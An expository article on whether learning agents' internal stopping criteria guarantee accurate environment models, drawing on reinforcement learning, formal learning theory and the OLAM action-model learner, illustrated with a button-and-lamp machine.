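# Whether an Agent's Internal Convergence Criteria Guarantee an Accurate Model of Its Environment

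## What it means for a learned model to stop changing and to be accurate

An internal convergence criterion is a rule by which a learning agent decides, without access to the true environment, that its model of that environment is finished. The agent applies the rule using only its history, its model and its estimates of uncertainty. A robot that maps a warehouse may stop mapping once its map has stayed the same for an hour. A program that learns the rules of a game may stop experimenting once it can find no move whose outcome it is unsure of. Agents rely on such rules because they rarely have a true model to check their own against. Whether a satisfied criterion guarantees an accurate model depends on what "finished" and "accurate" mean. Researchers define each word in several ways, and a model can meet one definition without meeting the others.

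### Agents, environments and models

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that interacts with its environment only by choosing actions from a fixed list and receiving an observation after each one. In the paper's simplest example, the environment is a row of coins, some possibly biased. Each action tosses one coin, and the observation is heads or tails. The history is the full record of actions and observations so far. Formally, the environment is a function that takes a history and a next action and gives a probability for each possible observation. A policy is a function that takes a history and gives a probability for each action.

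A model is the agent's stand-in for the environment's function. The model class, or hypothesis class, is the set of models the agent can consider, such as every possible assignment of biases to the coins. The update rule determines how a new observation changes what the agent stores. No real agent can keep an endlessly growing history, so Lu and colleagues give theirs a summary of it with separate parts, including a "situational state" (where the agent is now) and an "epistemic state" (what it knows about how the environment works). In what follows, only a change in the model counts as an update, so the situational state can keep changing after the model has stopped.

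### The lamp machine

An example is a machine with one button and one lamp. The agent has two actions, "press" and "wait". The lamp flashes on the k-th press in a row, and the count resets to zero after a flash or a wait. The machine has k internal states, one for each count from 0 to k − 1, but the agent sees only whether the lamp flashes.

The simplest model of this machine has one state and predicts that the lamp never flashes. The real lamp flashes only at the end of k consecutive presses, so the model perfectly fits every history without such a run, however long.

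How long an agent can go on like this depends on its behavior. An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to press or wait needs 2^(k+1) − 2 steps on average to produce its first flash, which is 2,046 steps for k = 10 and about 2.1 million for k = 20. An agent that waits after every third press never produces a flash if k is greater than three.

If the longest run so far is nine presses and the lamp has stayed dark, a lamp with k = 10, k = 11 or k = 500 also fits the history. The version space is the set of models in the class that are consistent with everything observed so far. When observations are free of noise, learning amounts to shrinking this set.

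### Three kinds of internal criterion

The simplest criterion is a quiet period of n steps in which the model does not change. Practitioners apply a similar test informally to graphs of an agent's performance. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* that people commonly call an agent converged "when the learning curve levels off". If n is 500 and the lamp has k = 10, an agent that presses at random will see no flash in its first 500 steps nearly four times in five, and will then stop with the model "it never flashes". A larger n makes this mistake rarer for this lamp, but for every n, a lamp with a large enough k would stay dark for all n steps.

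Instead of waiting for a quiet period, an agent can stop when no experiment still available to it could cause an update. *Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning* (Lamanna, Saetti and colleagues, 2021) uses a rule of this kind in OLAM, an algorithm that learns the preconditions and effects of each action in a planning problem. OLAM halts when it can reach no state in which an action might still refine the model. But it works out which states are reachable from the model it has learned so far, so which experiments seem left to try depends on that same model. It also depends on the model class. An agent that considers only deterministic one-state machines has nothing left to try on the lamp after pressing once and waiting once, whereas an agent that considers every count up to 20 can still try pressing twenty times in a row.

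An agent can also stop when its estimated uncertainty falls below a threshold it has set. Lu and colleagues measure uncertainty about the environment as the expected number of bits still to be learned. Suppose the agent considers only lamps with counts from 1 to 8, all equally likely, so its uncertainty is 3 bits. Four presses in a row without a flash leave four candidates and 2 bits. Six leave two candidates and 1 bit, and seven leave zero bits, with the agent certain that k = 8. If the true k is 10, the agent is wrong, and the next press would reveal the error, but an agent that stops at zero bits never makes that press.

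Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, proposed a measure that counts only uncertainty relevant to reward, rather than all uncertainty about the environment. For each candidate environment, the measure considers the policy that would be best there and finds the gap between that policy's value in that environment and the agent's current estimate of its value. Exploration potential is the average of these gaps, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each candidate. The agent can compute this number without knowing the true environment, so it can check how close the number is to zero.

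It is less clear what a low exploration potential guarantees. Leike proves that an agent which simply follows its current estimates falls short of the best possible value by at most the sum of two terms. The first is the error in its estimate of its own policy's value, which vanishes over time. The second is the exploration potential divided by the probability that the agent gives to the true environment. The agent can compute its exploration potential but cannot determine that probability, since it does not know which candidate environment is the true one. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the agent gives the true environment a probability of 0.02, an exploration potential of 0.01 still allows a shortfall of one half from the second term.

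### Five senses of accuracy

The table below lists the demands from weakest to strongest, with k = 10 throughout. The last column gives a model that meets the demand in its row but fails the one in the next row.

| Sense of accuracy | What it requires | Passes here, fails in the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Small average error | Few or small errors on average, over situations that follow a stated distribution | "It never flashes", when the agent presses at random: wrong on one step in 2,046, namely at every flash |
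| On-policy accuracy | Correct predictions about the consequences of the actions the agent actually takes | "It never flashes", when the agent waits after every third press: wrong about the ten presses it could make |
| Reachable-state accuracy | Correct predictions in every state the agent can still get to | "It never flashes", when the agent has unplugged the machine for good: wrong about ten presses from the start |
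| Identical predictions | The same predictions as the environment for every action sequence | A counter with twenty states that flashes on the tenth and the twentieth press: wrong about the machine's inside |
| Identity | The same states and the same transitions as the true environment | |

The ordering depends on one condition, because on-policy accuracy implies a small average error only if the average is taken over the agent's own behaviour. The error rate depends on the distribution. "It never flashes" is wrong on about 0.05% of steps if the agent presses at random, on 10% if it always presses, and in 5% of cases if every combination of count and action has equal weight. *General agents contain world models* (2025) also uses equal weighting. It measures the error of a recovered model as the mean gap between its transition probabilities and the true ones over all transitions, however rarely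 an agent encounters them.

A model can have a small average error even if it has learned nothing about its environment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has a thousand rows, a model that rates all seven columns equally likely, whatever the board looks like, still predicts a legal move for more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full. They also trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, but when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that those predictions implied, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above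 other streets. The networks' route planning also broke down when detours were added.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered all the legal sequences of the environment if its next-step predictions are exactly right for every sequence that leads to every state. This isn't guaranteed if the predictions are only almost always right, because two different states can produce the same observations for a long time. On the lamp machine, counts 0 and 1 produce the same observations until the agent has pressed nine more times.

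A model's accuracy on the states an agent visits can also fall while the model stays the same. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports an experiment in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science tasks, in which one run kept its world model fixed while the agent's policy went on improving. By a quiet-period criterion, the fixed model was trivially the most converged in the experiment, but the share of observations it predicted exactly fell from 81% to 68%. In runs that kept updating the model from the same starting point, the share stayed between 84% and 86%. Each figure was measured on the states that the run's own policy visited, so the most likely explanation is that the better policy led the agent to states that the fixed model predicted poorly.

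On-policy accuracy avoids that problem because it is measured in the situations the agent actually encounters, but it has other limits. Leike assumes an agent whose estimate of the value of its own policy approaches the true value, and points out that the agent's model need not approach the truth. As Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains, the agent learns the value of the actions it takes but not of those it never takes. A false belief can therefore persist indefinitely if it discourages the agent from testing it.

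Reachable-state accuracy covers the untried actions, but only in states the agent can still reach when learning stops. Lamanna and colleagues prove that, from the state in which OLAM halts, a plan works according to the model it has at that point if and only if the plan works in reality. OLAM also returns a more cautious model, which includes every harmful effect that OLAM has not ruled out. Plans made with the cautious model are valid from any state, but it misses some plans that would have worked.

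The two strongest senses may not differ at all. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2012) represent a system as an infinite table, with a row for every history and a column for every "test", a sequence of actions together with the observations that might follow. Each entry is the probability of those observations, given those actions, after that history. They require a model to generate the table exactly, and they insist that the table is the system itself. For the lamp with k = 10, the table has ten distinct rows, one per count. The twenty-state counter generates the same table, so on this view it is a correct model with some redundant parts. The model "it never flashes" is incorrect because the rows of its table are all the same. Identity matters only to someone who wants to know how the machine works inside, and no observation through the interface can determine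 that.

### When a bounded agent has converged

Abel and colleagues define convergence without any notion of accuracy. They study bounded agents, which have finitely many internal states, a rule that updates the internal state after each action and observation, and a policy that chooses actions from the internal state alone.

Their definition of convergence in behaviour uses the smallest number of internal states that would suffice to reproduce everything the agent will do from time t on, whatever the environment returns. As t grows, this number can fall but not rise, and it cannot drop below one, so it must settle at some value. The agent's behaviour has converged once the number reaches that value. For example, someone who plays a row of slot machines and ends up pulling the same lever for ever needs only one state from then on.

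Their definition for performance compares how well the agent will do from any two moments after time t at which it is in the same internal state. The largest difference is the agent's "distortion", which likewise can only fall or stay level. If it falls to zero, performance changes only when the agent's internal state changes.

Suppose now that each flash of the lamp earns a reward, and consider an agent that waits for ever. One internal state is enough to reproduce its behaviour, and its expected reward is equally low at every moment. It has converged in both behaviour and performance, and it would have done so with the model "it never flashes", with the correct model, or with no model. An agent that presses for ever also needs just one internal state to reproduce its behaviour. But if performance means the reward on the next step, that state covers both the moment before a flash and the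 nine moments that are not followed by one, so the distortion never falls to zero. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that behaviour and performance can converge at different times.

Neither definition involves a model, let alone a correct one. An agent also could not use either as an internal criterion, because both depend on every future that can arise in the actual environment, and the agent is still trying to learn what that environment is like. Abel and colleagues leave methods for estimating the two quantities to future work. They also set aside convergence defined by uncertainty about the environment, which is the notion closest to a claim that the agent knows its environment.

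A good agent should not necessarily converge at all. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats every agent as searching through a set of fixed behaviours, and defines a continual learner as one that never stops searching. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes a setting in which the agent is a small part of the environment that simulates it, and makes the best use of its limited capacity by continuing to adapt. If such an agent changed little for a long time, that would suggest a problem.

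### Realizability, coverage and identifiability

A criterion ensures accuracy only under certain conditions, and the agent cannot determine from its own records whether they hold. One such condition is realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the model class. When it fails, the model is misspecified. It failed for the agent that considered counts only up to 8. It also fails for an agent whose models use only the last eight steps, because after eight dark presses the count may be 8 or 9, and the next press will produce a flash only if the count is 9.

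*Optimistic MLE* (2022) calls this assumption, realizability, standard in most theoretical work on reinforcement learning, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it universal among methods that approximate the environment's dynamics or its optimal values. In *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024), the user picks the class, which may be a deep neural network, and the analysis assumes that the class contains the truth. Learning can be slow even when realizability holds, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that guarantees of efficient learning need further assumptions about the structure of the environment. For example, suppose a lamp flashes only after a secret sequence of ten actions, each a press or a wait. The agent may have all 1,024 possible sequences in its class and still need about a thousand steps to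 find the right one.

Coverage means that the agent's experience includes every situation in which rival models would disagree. An agent that has never pressed more than nine times in a row lacks the coverage to distinguish "k = 10" from "it never flashes". *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026), which is mainly about when a planner should stop refining a plan, includes an experiment in which a world model was trained without data from one region. Further learning during use raised the agent's success on tasks that required it to enter that region.

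Identifiability means that the agent can obtain observations that distinguish the different models in the class. It depends on what the agent could do, whereas coverage depends on what the agent has done. While the machine is plugged in, "k = 10" and "k = 11" are identifiable because ten presses in a row distinguish them. Once the agent has permanently unplugged the machine, they are no longer identifiable, because no observation it can still make would distinguish them.

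In a deterministic environment without noise, the three conditions together are enough to leave only the true environment in the version space. Realizability means that the class contains the true environment, which stays in the version space because no observation contradicts it. Identifiability means that each rival disagrees with the true environment in some situation the agent can bring about. Coverage means that the agent has already been in that situation, and the observation there eliminated the rival. If the class also contains redundant copies of the true environment, such as the twenty-state counter, strict identifiability fails and the copies survive too, but they don't matter to an agent that needs only correct predictions.

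## When a learner can know that it has finished

An agent can have an accurate model without being able to tell that it has one. Suppose the lamp machine is broken, so the lamp never flashes, and the agent correctly believes this from the start. After a million steps, a working lamp with a k of two million would have looked exactly the same. If the agent's model class sets no upper limit on k, some working lamp will always fit the history.

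### The indistinguishability argument

The broken lamp is one case of a general argument about internal convergence criteria:

1. The criterion depends only on the agent's history. (The agent also computes its model and its uncertainty from the history, so these add no independent information.)
2. Two environments in the model class can both produce the history on which the agent stops.
3. The two environments behave differently in some situation outside that history.
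4. So the agent stops in both environments with the same model, and the model is wrong in at least one of them.

An agent that presses nine times, sees no flash and stops will do this whether k is 10 or 11. If it settles on k = 10, it is wrong on every machine with k = 11. Satisfying the criterion therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate model unless a further assumption makes one of the premises false. The argument doesn't show that the agent is wrong, or even likely to be wrong, about the machine in front of it.

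An internal criterion depends, by definition, on the agent's history. An agent could avoid this dependence by asking someone who knows the true environment whether its whole model is correct, but then the criterion would no longer be internal. If the agent can ask only narrower questions, such as what happens on the twelfth press, the answers only add to its history.

The premise that two environments share the history is easier to remove. If the agent knows that the lamp is either broken or has a k of at most 20, twenty presses in a row leave only one candidate. This requires realizability (the limit of 20 must be correct), coverage (the agent must make the twenty presses), and determinism. If a working lamp fails to flash one time in ten, twenty dark presses do not rule out k = 20.

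Whether the difference between the two environments matters depends on the sense of accuracy. An agent that will always wait after every third press never reaches a situation in which k = 10 and k = 11 differ, so either model is accurate on-policy for that agent. The agent can also make a weaker claim, such as "The first nine presses never produce a flash." That claim is true in every candidate that remains after nine dark presses, and the argument does not apply to claims on which all the candidates agree.

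The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the chance of error when the agent acts at random. Suppose the agent presses at random for 500 steps, on either the broken lamp or the working lamp with k = 10, and then chooses a model. Any history in which the working lamp stays dark is equally probable on the broken lamp, and whatever model the agent chooses after it is wrong for one of the two. The agent's chances of error on the two lamps therefore add up to at least the probability that the working lamp stays dark, which is about 79%. So on at least one of the lamps, the agent chooses a wrong model at least 39% of the time, however it makes the choice.

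### How long the lamp stays dark

The waiting time for a flash follows from a short calculation. Let E(k) be the average number of steps that an agent tossing a fair coin needs to press k times in a row. It first has to press k − 1 times in a row, which takes E(k − 1) steps on average, and then take one more step. Half the time that step is a press, and the lamp flashes. The other half it is a wait, and the agent starts again from zero with another E(k) steps ahead of it on average. So

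E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + ½E(k),

which rearranges to E(k) = 2E(k − 1) + 2. Since E(0) = 0, the values run 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, and in general E(k) = 2^(k+1) − 2. This is where the 2,046 steps for k = 10 and the 2.1 million for k = 20 come from.

These are averages, and the wait varies widely. For k = 10, about 37% of runs are still dark after 2,046 steps, and 5% are still dark after about 6,100. Adding one to k roughly doubles both step counts.

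Changing the agent's behaviour helps far more than waiting longer. If the agent presses with probability q at each step, the same calculation gives an average of (q^(−k) − 1)/(1 − q) steps. For k = 20, raising q to 0.9 cuts the average from 2.1 million steps to about 72, and an agent that always presses needs exactly 20.

### What a quiet spell shows

A quiet spell is evidence about how often the model fails, provided that the trials are independent. Suppose that each trial has a probability of at least p of producing an observation that contradicts the model. Then the chance of n trials without a surprise is at most (1 − p)^n, which is no more than e^(−pn). This is at most δ as long as

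n ≥ ln(1/δ) / p.

For p = 1% and δ = 5%, n is about 300. So 300 trials without a surprise exclude a surprise rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. This means that a model with a surprise rate that high would pass the test less than one time in twenty, not that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being right. A model with a surprise rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass 97% of the time.

The 5% figure holds for a test whose length the agent fixes in advance. An agent that carries on until it has seen 300 quiet trials in a row will get them eventually, even if its model never improves. With a surprise rate that stays at 1%, it needs about 1,940 trials on average. (This is the lamp formula again, with q = 0.99 and quiet trials in place of presses.)

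An agent's own trajectory rarely consists of independent trials. Each step starts from the state the previous step produced, and the agent chooses its next action using the model it is supposed to be testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) points out that, without independence, the probability of a single observation does not determine the probability of a sequence. For example, if k = 10, the agent that waits after every third press learns no more from three million quiet steps than from the first four, because it keeps repeating the same harmless experiment.

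The formula holds as long as every trial has at least a probability p of a surprise, whatever happened on the earlier trials, so the trials need not be fully independent. An agent that presses at random meets this condition if it counts each block of ten steps as one trial. When k = 10, ten presses in a row always include a flash, so each block has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of one. By the formula, about 3,070 dark blocks, or 30,700 steps, exclude k = 10 at 95% confidence. This bound is valid, though it requires about five times as many steps as the exact calculation.

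Even so, the agent has to know p. If k is unknown, the corresponding chance in each block of k steps is 1 in 2^k, which can be arbitrarily small.

### Identification in the limit

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold introduced a standard of success that does not require the learner to know when it has succeeded. Gold was studying how a language could be learned from examples. A teacher picks a language from a known class and presents its sentences one by one, in any order, so that every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence the learner guesses the language. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles on a correct one and never changes it.

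Gold contrasted identification in the limit with finite identification, in which the learner gives a single answer after finitely many observations and that answer must be correct. For example, a learner that knows only that the language is finite can always guess that it contains exactly the sentences seen so far. This guess will be right once every sentence in the language has appeared, but the learner can't tell when that has happened, so it identifies the language in the limit but not finitely.

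For some classes of languages, no learner can meet even this weaker standard. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) notes that Gold proved identification in the limit impossible in general. The proof uses a teacher who chooses what to present based on the learner's guesses. Suppose the class contains the languages {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on, together with the infinite language that includes all of these strings. The teacher repeats "a" until the learner guesses {a}, which it must eventually do because {a} could be the correct language. The teacher then adds "aa" and waits for the learner to guess {a, aa}, and so on without end. Over this endless process, the teacher presents every string of the infinite language, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

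The lamp is an easier problem because a dark lamp is also informative. Suppose the class contains the broken lamp and every working lamp, with no limit on k. An agent that always presses and believes the lamp is broken until it flashes will identify every machine in the class in the limit. If the first flash comes on the tenth press, the agent knows that k = 10. If the lamp is broken, the agent's belief is correct from the start, but the agent can never know that it is correct.

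The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a hypothesis verifiable if, whenever it is correct, finitely many observations rule out every alternative. A hypothesis is refutable if observations eventually contradict it whenever it is false. By these definitions, "k = 10" is both verifiable and refutable, but "the lamp is broken" is only refutable.

Some hypotheses can be neither proved nor refuted by a finite amount of evidence, and for these the absence of contradictions means very little. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between "all but finitely many swans are white" and "all but finitely many swans are black". Any finite number of black swans could be exceptions to the rule that swans are white. A learner that gives up a hypothesis only when the evidence contradicts it may therefore settle permanently on the false one. A learner that switches whenever more than 70% of the swans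 seen so far have the other colour gets the right answer in the limit.

### Definite finite tell-tales

A learner can know that it has finished exactly when every environment in the class has a definite finite tell-tale. This is a finite set of observations that are all possible in that environment but not all possible in any other member of the class. For the lamp with k = 10, "nine dark presses and then a flash" is a tell-tale. The broken lamp has none if k has no limit, but if k is at most 20, twenty dark presses in a row are enough.

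A class is finitely identifiable if and only if some algorithm, given any member of the class, produces a definite finite tell-tale for it. This theorem dates to work published in 1992. Given such an algorithm, the learner waits until its observations include one of the tell-tales, then names the matching environment. No other member of the class could have produced those observations, so the answer is correct.

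Conversely, a successful learner must answer only after seeing observations that no rival environment could have produced. Otherwise, the data could continue as the rival's data, and the learner, which cannot revise its answer, would be wrong. The observations on which it answers must therefore be a definite finite tell-tale. By the same indistinguishability argument as before, a class is finitely identifiable when, for every member, the learner can wait for a history that no rival shares.

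*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) states the same theorem for learners with unlimited computing power, for whom it is enough that the tell-tales exist. It also gives a very small example of how a learner can be right without knowing it. In one possible world the learner will eventually observe both p and q, and in the other only q. A learner that believes it is in the q-only world until p appears will always end up right. But the q-only world has no definite finite tell-tale, because everything the learner can observe there is also observable in the other world.

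The computer scientist Dana Angluin gave a similar characterization of identification in the limit, using a weaker kind of tell-tale. Her tell-tale is a finite set of sentences from a language such that no strictly smaller language in the class contains them all. Once the learner has seen all of these sentences, it can guess that language without getting stuck on a guess that is too large. If the guess is wrong, the true language must contain some sentence outside it, and that sentence will eventually appear and refute the guess. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) explains that the learner also needs a way to obtain these sets, so their existence alone isn't enough.

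### Learning what an action does

The distinction applies to agents that learn the effects of their actions. In *Learning Actions Models*, Bolander and Gierasimczuk (2015) describe the world with a finite list of facts, each true or false. The learner receives pairs of states, one from before an action and one from after it. At each point, it may output a model of the action or remain undecided. In finite identification, it may output a model only once.

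They prove that deterministic actions are finitely identifiable if the learner can fully observe their effects. With n true-or-false facts there are 2^n states, and a learner that has seen the outcome of a deterministic action in every state knows exactly what the action does. One of their examples is a button that may turn a light on, turn it off, switch it to the other setting or do nothing. If the light is off and pressing the button turns it on, the button either always turns the light on or switches it. The learner can find out which by pressing it again while the light is on, since the light will stay on in the first case and go off in the second.

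Reaching this certainty can take many observations. To learn the general class of deterministic actions, Bolander and Gierasimczuk's learner waits until it has seen an outcome from every state. For an action that adds one to a 20-bit counter, that is more than a million states.

Non-deterministic actions are not finitely identifiable. Suppose a coin is fake and always lands tails. No finite number of tosses can rule out that the coin is fair and will later land heads, so the learner can never safely conclude that tails is the only outcome. If the learner knows in advance that the coin always lands on the same side, a single toss is enough. The coin and the observation are the same in both cases, and only the model class differs.

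The general proof follows the same pattern. It uses two actions, the second of which has all the outcomes of the first and some extra ones. The learner sees only the first action's outcomes until it commits itself, as it eventually must, and then the extra ones begin to appear.

Non-deterministic actions are still identifiable in the limit. There are only finitely many pairs of states, so a learner can always guess that the possible outcomes are exactly those it has seen. This guess becomes correct once every possible outcome has appeared, but the learner cannot tell when this has happened.

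Bolander and Gierasimczuk's framework does not use probabilities, but an agent that does can become confident about the coin without being certain. If the agent knows that the coin is either fair or fake, five tails in a row exclude the fair coin at 95% confidence, because a fair coin produces them only one time in 32. But if the coin might land heads once in a million tosses, the agent needs about three million tails in a row for the same confidence. As with the lamp, the agent has to assume a minimum probability for the event it hasn't yet seen.

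Bolander and Gierasimczuk assume that the stream of observations contains every transition the action can produce from every state. For an agent that acts, this is the most demanding assumption in these theorems. Their learner doesn't choose what it sees, and consecutive observations need not follow on from each other. The theorems don't cover a learner that selects its own actions and observes one continuous sequence of results, which they leave for later work.

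Their assumption guarantees coverage. But a robot that has rolled down a one-way ramp can't go back to see what an action does at the top. It may never finish learning even a deterministic action, because it can no longer make the observations in the tell-tale.

### Settling without a certificate

Recent work distinguishes a learner that has stopped changing from one that can tell it is right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan replaced Gold's goal of identifying the language with the easier goal of producing new sentences that belong to it. They proved that a learner can do this in the limit for every countable collection of languages. But their learner may keep changing its output forever, and it never finds out whether it has begun to succeed.

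*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) studies two stronger requirements. Generation is stable if the learner eventually settles on one infinite set of valid sentences. It is certifiable if the learner can also issue a sound certificate at some finite time, computed from the examples it has seen. Soundness means that the learner may issue the certificate only when its output is valid in every language of the collection that fits those examples.

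A learner that can certify its output can also make that output stable by keeping it once certified. But Mansouri and colleagues prove that, for some collections, a learner can settle on a valid output even though no learner can always certify one.

They also consider learners that may ask whether particular strings belong to the language. With such questions, requiring stability no longer excludes anything, but requiring a certificate still does. This suggests that designing its own experiments may help an agent settle on a correct answer without letting it know that it has done so. If the true language is not in the collection, a learner can also follow the definition exactly and still certify a wrong output.

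### "No bell in us tolls"

William James distinguished two views of inquiry in *The Will to Believe*, an address published in 1896, long before computer scientists gave the distinction a mathematical form. On the "absolutist" view, people can reach the truth and can also know when they have reached it. On the "empiricist" view, which James held, they may reach it but cannot infallibly know when.

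James wanted to defend religious belief in the absence of proof. He argued that because no bell rings when we have found the truth, waiting for certainty is also a risky choice. He thought that scientists can usually wait without much harm. Often, an agent that has to act can't, and every further experiment takes time.

Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, cites James's phrase and formalizes the idea. A method converges to the correct hypothesis on a stream of data if, after some stage, it always gives that hypothesis. It is reliable if it converges on every stream that the inquirer's background knowledge allows. A reliable method will therefore reach such a stage on any of these streams, but it need not indicate when it has done so.

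A learner might also never have the whole truth at one time. Kelly and Glymour (1989), in *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, distinguish a learner that eventually reaches the complete truth from one that eventually settles each separate question. If a machine has an endless row of buttons, some of which light a lamp, an agent that tries them in order will eventually find out what any given button does, but at any point it will have tried only finitely many. Its model keeps improving but may never be completely correct.

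The best reason to value convergence in the limit is that refusing to go beyond the evidence does worse. Schulte compares two ornithologists who want to know whether all ravens are black. The bold one believes they are until a raven of another colour turns up, a method that ends up right whatever the ravens are like. The sceptical one gives no answer until the evidence entails it. If all the ravens they ever observe are black, the bold ornithologist is right throughout and the sceptic never answers.

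The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that convergence in the limit does not restrict what a learner believes in the meantime. A rule that ignores the first 1,000 tosses of a coin and then estimates sensibly has the same limit as a rule that is sensible from the start. Schulte replies that the objection is much weaker if the learner also aims to change its mind as rarely as possible.

In the lamp example, an agent that believes "broken" until the first flash changes its mind at most once. Suppose another agent guesses k = 12 after nine dark presses. If the lamp stays dark, this agent must eventually switch to "broken", and a flash on some later press would then force a second change. So to guarantee at most one change, an agent may believe "broken" or hold no opinion after a run of dark presses, but it may not guess a value of k.

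Minimizing changes of mind determines what the agent should conclude, but not how long it should wait before concluding anything. A deadline is harder to justify. Schulte reports that an agent can minimize its worst-case time to reach the truth only if the data will eventually entail the correct hypothesis, which never happens in the case of the broken lamp.

The guarantee of convergence in the limit covers a learner that keeps observing and remains willing to revise its model forever. An agent that freezes its model after 5,000 steps has given one final answer on finite evidence, so it must either rely on the assumptions of finite identification or accept some probability of error. Theorems about Bayesian agents do not remove this difficulty, because they describe the agents' beliefs as the evidence grows without limit.

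### Whether an agent can check its own assumptions

An agent might try to test the assumption on which its certainty depends. Suppose it believes k is at most 20, has pressed twenty times without lighting the lamp, and has concluded that the lamp is broken. To check the limit of 20, it could press another eighty times. If the lamp stays dark, that supports "broken" only on the assumption that k is at most 100, and the agent can question that limit too.

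The indistinguishability argument applies beyond the lamp to any test that an agent runs on its own assumptions, because the test takes the history as input. If the history could have arisen whether or not the assumption is true, the test gives the same result in both cases. James similarly wrote that when people claim to have conclusive evidence, their conviction that it is conclusive is "only one more subjective opinion added to the lot".

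An agent that can't confirm an assumption may still discover that it is false. A flash on the twenty-first press, for example, refutes the limit of 20. So it is worthwhile for an agent to keep comparing its predictions with what it sees after it has stopped experimenting. This check works only if the agent's ordinary behaviour sometimes takes it into situations where the assumption could fail, and an agent that is sure the lamp is broken has little reason to press the button.

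The regress ends when the assumption comes from outside the agent's own tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in many fields the crucial background assumptions are the ones that make reliable inquiry feasible. A machine's designer can often supply them. If the designer says that the lamp machine stores its count in four bits, and is right, then k is at most 16 and sixteen presses in a row are enough to settle the matter.

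## Stopping when no available experiment could change the model

Researchers in automated planning have built agents that stop when no experiment they can still run could change their model, and have proved how far the resulting model can be trusted. These guarantees are strong for an internal convergence criterion, but they depend on which states the agent can still reach and which models it considers.

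### Learning an action by elimination

A planning agent describes the world with a list of facts, each true or false. For every action, its model lists the facts that must be true for the action to work (the preconditions) and the facts that the action makes true or false (the effects). For example, when a robot arm picks up a box from a table, the preconditions are that the hand is empty and the box is on the table. The effects are that the box is in the hand, the hand is no longer empty and the box is no longer on the table.

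At first the robot knows which facts and actions exist, but not how they are connected. It can work out an action's preconditions by elimination. If the action works while some fact is false, that fact isn't a precondition. If the action fails, at least one fact that was false at the time is a precondition.

Suppose the robot starts with four candidate preconditions for picking up box A: the hand is empty, A is on the table, A is in the hand, and A is light. Every box in the room happens to be light.

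| Situation in which the robot tries to pick up A | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A on the table, hand empty | Works | "A is in the hand" is not a precondition |
| A already in the hand | Fails | "The hand is empty" or "A is on the table" is a precondition, or both are |
| A on the table, another box in the hand | Fails | "The hand is empty" is a precondition |
| A on a shelf, hand empty | Fails | "A is on the table" is a precondition |

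"A is light" stays on the list of candidates because only a successful attempt on a heavy box could remove it, and the room has no heavy boxes.

### How OLAM runs out of experiments

OLAM, the algorithm that Lamanna and colleagues developed, carries out this kind of elimination for all of an agent's actions at once. For each action it keeps four records:

- The listed preconditions start as every relevant fact. OLAM deletes a fact from the list when the action works without it.
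- The confirmed effects start empty. OLAM adds a fact when it sees the action change it.
- The possible effects start as every relevant fact. OLAM deletes a fact once it has seen what the action does to it. For example, a fact that was false and stayed false is not something the action makes true.
- After a failure, OLAM stores the group of listed preconditions that were false, since at least one of them must be real.

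OLAM then looks for a state in which trying some action could change these records. An action could do this if some of its listed preconditions are false in that state and OLAM has not already stored that exact group of false preconditions after a failure. It could also do this if all its listed preconditions are true and it might visibly change the state, by making a false fact true or a true fact false.

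A standard planner uses the model learned so far to search for a route to such a state. At the start, this model allows almost no actions because it lists every fact as a precondition. OLAM therefore begins by trying actions in its current state that the model rules out. As the lists of preconditions shrink, the planner can find longer routes. If a step fails, OLAM records the failure and plans again.

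OLAM stops when it can learn nothing more from any state reachable under its current model. In the room with light boxes, it has nothing more to learn about picking up A after the four attempts in the table.

### What OLAM's theorems guarantee

Lamanna and colleagues prove that OLAM always terminates. Every round changes at least one record, and the records can change only finitely many times because each action involves finitely many facts. The limit on the number of rounds can still be very large, because each group of facts that OLAM stores after a failure is a subset of the relevant facts, and 20 facts have more than a million subsets.

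They also prove two properties of the final model. Both hold in every state that is reachable, under the model, from the state in which learning ended:

- Correctness: if an action works according to the model, it works in reality, and every fact that the model predicts to be true afterwards is true.
- Integrity: if an action works in reality, it works according to the model, and every fact that is true afterwards is true in the model's prediction.

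Together, these properties make the model's predictions identical to what happens. From the final state, the model therefore permits all valid plans and no others. If an exhaustive search of the model finds no route to a goal, the agent can conclude that no route exists in reality.

The proof relies on the stopping rule. Suppose the model forbids an action in a reachable state. Then some of the action's listed preconditions are false in that state. Since OLAM has stopped, it must already have stored this group of false preconditions after a failure, so at least one of them is a real precondition. The action therefore can't work in that state in the real environment either.

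When OLAM stops under this rule, it cannot have overlooked a reachable state, even though it uses the model it is checking to work out which states are reachable. In the final state, the model is right about which actions work and where they lead, so it is right about which states are one step away. The same is true in each of those states, and so on.

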